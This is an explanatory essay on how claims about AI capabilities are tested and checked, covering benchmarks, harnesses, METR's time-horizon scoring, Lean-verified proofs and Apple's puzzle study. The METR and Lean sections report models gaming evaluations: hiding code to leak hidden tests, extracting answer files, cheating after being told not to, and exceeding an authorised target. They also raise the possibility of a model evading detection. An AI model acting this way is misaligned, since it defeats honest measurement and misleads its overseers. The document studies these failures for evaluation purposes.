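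Yang Yue and colleagues tried to distinguish between the two views in 2025 by giving models many attempts at each problem. Suppose a pretrained model solves each of two problems 2 per cent of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves one of them 90 per cent of the time and never solves the other. With one attempt per problem, its average score has risen from 2 to 45 per cent. But with 128 attempts, the pretrained model has a 92 per cent chance of solving each problem at least once, while the trained model can solve only one. In several open models, Yue and colleagues found that the trained versions did better with one attempt, but the pretrained versions overtook them with tens or hundreds. This suggests that reinforcement learning had mostly made the models more reliable at giving good answers they could already produce.

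However, a model that guesses often enough will sometimes reach the right number by faulty reasoning. When Xumeng Wen and colleagues also required the reasoning to be correct, they found that a model given further training kept its advantage over its pretrained version even when both had many attempts.

Aayush Karan and Yilun Du tested the first view more directly later that year. They left a pretrained model unchanged and sampled from it in a way that favours complete answers it already gives a high probability. For example, if two answers have probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent, raising both to the fourth power and rescaling gives 84 and 16. For one small model, the method raised accuracy on competition mathematics from about 50 to 75 per cent, close to the 79 per cent that reinforcement learning achieved. At least for this model, most of the gain from reinforcement learning was available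 without further training.

That result may not hold for other models. Rulin Shao and colleagues found that rewarding answers at random raised the score of a model from the same family, Qwen, by 21 points on a mathematics test, compared with 29 points for rewarding correct answers. Models from other families gained little from random rewards or got worse. Qwen seems to have already had useful behaviors that almost any further training brought out, and other researchers found signs that its pretraining data included some of the test questions. Experiments on Qwen alone therefore probably exaggerate how much of the improvement from reinforcement learning comes from drawing out abilities a model already has.

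Lifan Yuan and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing functions that rearrange strings of letters and giving them meaningless names, so they could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. After a model had learned each function separately, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train it to apply one function to the result of another. The model could then handle longer combinations than those it was trained on. When the researchers instead trained it to predict the text of correct solutions to the same problems, it did not generalise in this way. In this experiment, reinforcement learning taught the model a general skill of combining functions, though it had to learn the individual functions first.

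In December 2025 Charlie Zhang and colleagues reported an experiment that helps reconcile these results. They trained small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic word problems, so they knew exactly what each stage of training had taught. Reinforcement learning extended the models to problems with more steps than they had seen in pretraining, but only when the practice problems were slightly too hard for them. Practising on easy problems mainly made the models more reliable, and practising on problems that were far too hard helped little. The models could transfer a skill to a new kind of story only if pretraining had included some examples of that kind, although 1 per cent of the data could be enough.

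Both views are therefore probably partly right for large models. Pretraining provides knowledge and partial skills, without which trial and error would rarely succeed, and reinforcement learning can combine these into abilities the pretrained model lacked. Nobody outside the leading developers can say how much each contributes, because these experiments used small or medium-sized open models and far less reinforcement learning than those developers now use.

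Some gains involve no change to the model. In December 2025 a system by Poetiq scored 54 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 by having Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly propose, test and revise its answers, while the model alone scored about 31 per cent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect on a newer version of the test from letting a model keep its earlier reasoning. Both methods draw out an ability, but that ability belongs to the model and the surrounding software together. If the sufficiency claim is about prediction alone, not all of the score counts as evidence for it.

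A small part of these results does not require pretraining. ARC Prize gave an award to CompressARC, a small network that starts with random parameters and learns from a single puzzle by searching for a short description of it. It solved about 20 to 34 per cent of the original ARC puzzles and 4 per cent of ARC-AGI-2. Its ARC-AGI-2 score is slightly higher than o3's in May 2025, though the two may not be strictly comparable. This method is closer to the compression argument than to ordinary next-token training.

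The two views lead to different forecasts. If reinforcement learning mostly draws out abilities that models acquired in pretraining, its gains should shrink as fewer of those abilities remain unused, and further progress will need more or better pretraining. If it adds abilities, progress should continue wherever developers can check answers automatically and be slower elsewhere. Mathematics seems to fit the second forecast so far, since its answers, as Mint observes, are either right or wrong. But mathematics is also unusually well covered in writing, so models had a great deal of it to learn in pretraining. Law and materials science, both among the fields in GDPx, would be more informative because much of the work there has no answer that a program can check.

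## How extraordinary AI claims have been checked

The companies that sell AI systems were the first to announce many of the results in the record of capabilities. An impressive result is good evidence of an ability only if it is unlikely to have another explanation, such as leaked test questions, a generous test setup or help from people. For several claims made in 2026, outsiders could test some of these explanations but not others.

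### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is the version of Chollet's test made up of small games without instructions. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7 per cent in one setup and 99.9 per cent in another.

The setups differed in the harness, the software that shows the model the state of the game and passes its moves back. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes down. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's tools to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and to compress long conversations. The higher score also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the Provider Adapter even when its reasoning was set to "none". That is 34 points above its best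 result with the Standard harness.

Many news reports compared the 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, without mentioning that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The Next Web admits that its own launch coverage did this. With both models in the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, which is still an eightfold increase that a difference in harness cannot explain.

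ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, which also allows a fair comparison between companies. But people remember earlier moves without writing them down, while the Standard harness treats a model like a person who remembers only what is in a notebook between moves. The Provider Adapter is therefore closer to how people play. The lower score is better for comparing models, and the higher one shows what a system built around Astra can do.

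ARC Prize had also tested about 500 members of the public. With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 per cent of levels. Before launching the test, ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people even when it solved a game. Because that prediction failed, the result is more informative, especially under Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning. However, the measure does not count what Astra experienced in training or how much it calculates between actions, whereas a person may find it easier to press a button and see what happens.

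ARC Prize used unpublished games for these scores, so Astra is unlikely to have memorised the solutions. It could still have been trained on the published games, which are of the same kind.

OpenAI's launch page for Astra quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation calling the model a "meaningful step change", and people soon cited the 99.9 per cent score in arguments about whether AGI had arrived. ARC Prize does not claim that it has, and said when it launched the test that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games in the test have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike many real-world problems. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses and labels them separately.

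### Scoring a model that cheats

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their ability on software tasks by a "50% time horizon". This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve of this form to the model's results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person would need, h is the horizon and b determines how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that probability is one half.

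When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic software. On one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 40. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400.

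An invented example shows why the scoring rule can matter so much. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that would take a person 16 hours. It succeeds honestly in three, cheats in four and fails in three. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 70 per cent if it counts as success and 50 per cent if the researchers discard the cheating attempts. The horizon is therefore below, above or equal to 16 hours, respectively.

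Counting cheating as failure shows how often the model did the task as instructed, but it may understate the model's ability, because a model that took a shortcut might have succeeded without it. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model could get past the test, including by cheating. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. If a model cheats mostly on tasks it finds hard, discarding those attempts also makes it look more capable than it is.

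METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. Based on Sol's other test scores and the long-term trend, it judged that the model was not far ahead of its best rivals. OpenAI supplied those scores, and its legal and communications teams had to approve METR's post. METR reports that this review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

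A drop in detected cheating would not necessarily solve the problem. In one of OpenAI's later tests, Sol without its production safeguards went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time, while Astra never did. Astra may behave better, or it may have learned to avoid detection. METR had warned that this might be the reason if future models showed far less of this behaviour.

### A test that rejected correct answers

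SWE-bench Verified is a programming test made up of 500 real problems from open-source software. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having programmers screen out faulty problems from a larger collection. A model has to change the code, and hidden tests are used to check whether the change works. *AI 2027* used SWE-bench Verified in its unsuccessful forecast.

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 coding benchmark problems that models often failed. At least 82 of them (59.4 per cent) had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems. It concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well, and in September Epoch AI rated it "Flawed".

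These two faults distort scores in opposite directions. Eighty-two problems are about 16 per cent of the set, so a programmer who solved everything correctly but had never seen the tests might score only about 84 per cent. A higher score could therefore reflect memory rather than skill. OpenAI audited only problems that models often failed, so the audit provides little evidence about tests that accept wrong solutions.

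Nguyen gives two conditions for treating a benchmark score as evidence of a wider ability. The model must not have trained on the test, and it must have learned the intended concept instead of a shortcut. As an example of a shortcut, he cites image classifiers that recognise cows much more readily on grass than on a beach. SWE-bench Verified failed the first condition, and passing a test by extracting its hidden answers violates the second.

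### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics offers a much stronger check. In the programming language Lean, people or AI systems write out a proof in full, and a small program called a kernel checks that each step follows by the rules of logic. The result does not depend on who wrote the proof or how persuasive it sounds. This is useful because AI systems cheat in mathematics too. The Next Web reports that DeepMind ran 100 agents on 71 conjectures written in Lean, and 14 per cent cheated after being told not to.

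OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, that an internal system had solved one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. OpenAI's proof shows that a smooth outside force can set a fluid at rest moving so that its speed grows without limit in a finite time, although its energy stays finite.

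Clay's official statement of the problem allows four answers. Two require a proof that smooth flows always stay smooth. The other two require an example of a smooth flow that breaks down, and the example may include an outside force. OpenAI claims both of the breakdown answers. Its proof does not show whether a flow can break down without an outside force.

The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* emphasises that anyone can run the check, because OpenAI published its Lean files. Human checking is slower. In Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*, the mathematical physicist Gregory Eyink said in September that he didn't think anyone had completely verified the 166-page paper. Clay described the problem as "apparently" settled, according to the Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, but its rules require two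 years in print and general acceptance by mathematicians. The same article reports that on 20 November Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, claimed that the breakdown can happen without any outside force. They had not yet released the data behind a key step, so nobody could fully check the claim.

On the same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. He had worked with Claude, and the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. The communities had checked four things, each to guard against a different failure.

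One question was whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Mistakes are easy to make here. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, 2 − 3 equals 0, so a formula that looks right can have an unintended meaning. The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it. Dozens of people also confirmed that the code ran without errors, and two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proved was exactly the one in Mathlib.

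Finally, several separate checking programs accepted the proof, which makes it unlikely that a bug in one of them let an error through. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that two of these programs have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof. The communities ran the checks on an inert copy, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

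A dishonest proof could also assume its conclusion as an extra axiom. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) found that the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. He ran his checks with Claude Code, made by the company whose model had helped write the proof, but separate programs that other people could run produced the results.

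By early December, Clay had not decided whether to award the prize, and nobody had published a complete human-readable account, according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge had also apologised for joking that the work ran to 250,000 pages, a figure that news reports had repeated as fact. Dozens of people had run the 17 million lines of code, but no outsider could have checked the page count.

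### How the systems found the proofs

A checked proof establishes that a theorem follows from the axioms. The proof would be just as valid if someone had copied it from an unpublished notebook, so the check does not show how the system found it.

The system could not have found a proof this long by blind guessing. If a proof has 1,000 steps with ten choices at each, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences to try. The system must have been able to tell which steps were promising, but it may have had help.

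OpenAI's account of the Navier–Stokes proof describes a good deal of human direction. The company began the project after hearing rumours that two of the prize problems had been solved. Its researchers told some groups of agents to look for a proof that flows stay smooth and others to look for a breakdown. After the agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, the researchers moved agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to combine the most useful ideas from different groups. The successful group contained about 10,000 agents and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started.

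The central strategy also came from people. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had found a way to combine infinitely many well-behaved solutions into one that breaks down. But the outside force in their construction was no longer smooth, and OpenAI's agents appear to have solved that remaining problem. This is evidence that the system could complete a promising approach, which is a narrower ability than inventing one. The result is no less of an achievement, since human mathematicians build on earlier work too.

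Another possible source of help is harder to assess. Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI's system had benefited from drafts that he and Alpöge had kept in Codex. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the work. It initially said it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but later said an internal investigation had ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's prompts. OpenAI also points out that the two proofs differ significantly, which counts against direct copying. An outside examination of the training data and the agents' messages would be much better evidence than OpenAI's internal investigation.

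One famous theorem is also weak evidence of how often a system succeeds. The 722 manuscripts OpenAI released in October are better evidence. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the model attempted about 4,000 problems and that the manuscripts form 372 groups of results. If we assume that each group corresponds to one problem, about 9 per cent of the attempts led to a published result. Nearly all the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt, so step-by-step human guidance cannot explain them.

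The evidence that the manuscripts are correct is less uniform, because many have Lean proofs but others do not. The Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* describes the release as covering number theory, algebraic geometry and other fields. This breadth within mathematics is impressive, but it does not show that the model could run a laboratory or manage a company.

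### The disputed enzyme discovery

Biology has no equivalent of Lean. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen had been studying the system for four years, and that the group said it had shared its findings with Claude.

Other laboratories can repeat the experiments to check whether the enzymes work as described. Whether Claude discovered them depends on what it had been told. If the Copenhagen group had already supplied the central idea, Claude might have contributed only a summary or an obvious next step, and the phrase "helped discover" could still be true.

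Both parties have an interest in the credit, so their statements alone cannot settle the dispute. A complete, dated record of everything Claude received would be far better evidence. Future claims would be easier to judge if a laboratory sealed an unpublished finding and then tested whether a model could reach it from public data.

### What each check rules out

Each of these cases depended on a different kind of check, and none of the checks rules out every other explanation.

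| Check | Explanation it makes unlikely | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed harness and cost | A more generous setup produced the improvement | Leaked or faulty questions |
| Unpublished test items | The model remembered the answers | Practice on very similar items |
| Prediction registered in advance | Someone chose the success, or its meaning, afterwards | Whether the test measures the right thing |
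| Independent replication | The first team made a mistake or favoured its own system | A flaw that both studies share |
| Intervention on the mechanism | A representation inside the model accompanies the behaviour without causing it | Whether the mechanism works on other tasks |
| Formal proof | The argument contains an error | How the system found it and what else it can do |

The first five checks are ordered roughly from easiest to hardest to arrange. A company can disclose its harness in an afternoon, but an intervention requires access to the model and some idea of what to change. Formal proof does not fit on this scale. It establishes a theorem with near certainty but provides almost none of the other information needed for a claim about general intelligence.

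Interventions matter most for claims about how a system works. ARC Prize describes Astra as turning unfamiliar games into "compact symbolic world models", because its notes recorded objects, rules and plans in a precise shorthand. The notes are suggestive, but Astra may have chosen some moves without using them. Researchers could test this by changing a rule in the notes and checking whether Astra's next moves change to match. They used a similar intervention on Claude when they swapped its representation of one language for another.

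Nguyen divides rigour in AI into three kinds. Operational rigour means making sure systems perform reliably, epistemic rigour means establishing scientific knowledge about them, and conceptual rigour means using clear terms. He argues that modern AI relies mostly on operational rigour in place of a theory that would predict when systems fail. Disclosing harnesses and keeping test items unpublished are forms of operational rigour, while advance predictions, replications and interventions help more to explain why a system succeeds.

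Nguyen also separates two meanings of reproducibility, which are getting similar numbers when an experiment is repeated and reaching the same conclusion when the setup is varied. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, another run with the Standard harness might give a score close to 62.7 per cent, but it would be wrong to conclude that Astra could not master the games, because the same model could master them with a different harness.

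Lean could settle the Riemann hypothesis because mathematicians had agreed on its exact statement. Nguyen notes that formal verification generally works only where people can specify correctness precisely, and the competing definitions of general intelligence prevent this.

### Apple's claim of incapacity

Claims that a system cannot do something need the same checks. In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested models that write out their reasoning, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on four kinds of puzzle. Accuracy fell to zero once the puzzles were large enough. Near that size, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

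One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the models had to list every move. Errors compound here as in LeCun's argument. If a model had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of error on each move, it would solve the five-disc puzzle 86 per cent of the time, but the ten-disc puzzle, which takes 1,023 moves, only 0.6 per cent of the time. Its accuracy would appear to collapse even though its ability to choose the next move had not changed.

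A reply by Alex Lawsen, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, made a more damaging criticism. Another puzzle asks how pairs of people can cross a river under certain restrictions. It has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet the Apple team had counted the models' answers as failures. Lawsen also objected that the largest Hanoi puzzles needed more text than the models could produce. When he asked instead for a program that would print the moves, models could write one for 15 discs.

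That last result is weak evidence of planning, because the program appears in many textbooks. The limit on text also doesn't explain every failure. Later that summer, Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the tests in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. Models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, even when they could solve it in smaller stages. But when the researchers used only solvable river crossings, models solved some with more than 100 pairs.

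The best evidence for Apple's conclusion comes from a comparison of two solvable puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river crossing that takes only 11, so the number of moves cannot explain the failure. The model may have done better on the Tower of Hanoi because it had seen that more famous puzzle many times.

The study therefore found real weaknesses in models from early 2025, although its test design exaggerated them. It does not show that models of this general type cannot learn to solve unfamiliar problems. Astra's results on games it had to work out for itself are evidence against that broader claim.

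### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge in particular situations. People who know the grammar of their language still lose track of long sentences when they are tired. In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that comparisons between people and machines need the same distinction, because a machine can also fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested.

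With ARC Prize's official harness, no leading model had got past the first level of one of the games. In July 2026, OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 Sol solving all six levels when it could keep its earlier reasoning and compress long conversations. The official result therefore reflected a limit on the model's memory and was not evidence that it could not learn the game.

Good performance can also mislead, as it did with Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer, because the horse had been reacting to tiny movements that people made without noticing. Pfungst could test the claim without a theory of how horses think, by removing the suspected source of help.

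People often overestimate AI's abilities by interpreting a model's test score as they would a person's. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin warn about this mistake with IQ tests. For example, a language model that passes a medical exam may have memorised millions of exam questions, which a person who passes probably hasn't done.

In 2024, Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf described two ways of making the opposite mistake, underestimating a model. One is to overlook obstacles that prevent a model from showing an ability it has. The other is to deny that a model has an ability because it uses a different method from people. Haiku adds 36 and 59 differently from the way schools teach, but that alone is no reason to say it cannot add. Critics also sometimes hold models to a standard that people would fail. Few people could write out 1,023 moves of the Tower of Hanoi without a mistake.

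The distinction can become an excuse, because a model's defenders can always suggest that it would have succeeded with a better prompt or harness. To prevent this, researchers can decide in advance what help to allow and check that it does not supply the ability being tested. Letting a model keep its earlier reasoning gives it only what it has already worked out, but telling it a game's rules would defeat the purpose of ARC-AGI-3.

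Researchers can also check a claim by giving a weaker model the same help. OpenAI's settings tripled Sol's scores. If Sol started at 7.8 per cent, that would raise its score to about 23 per cent. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with similar tools, so most of the difference between their scores probably comes from the model.
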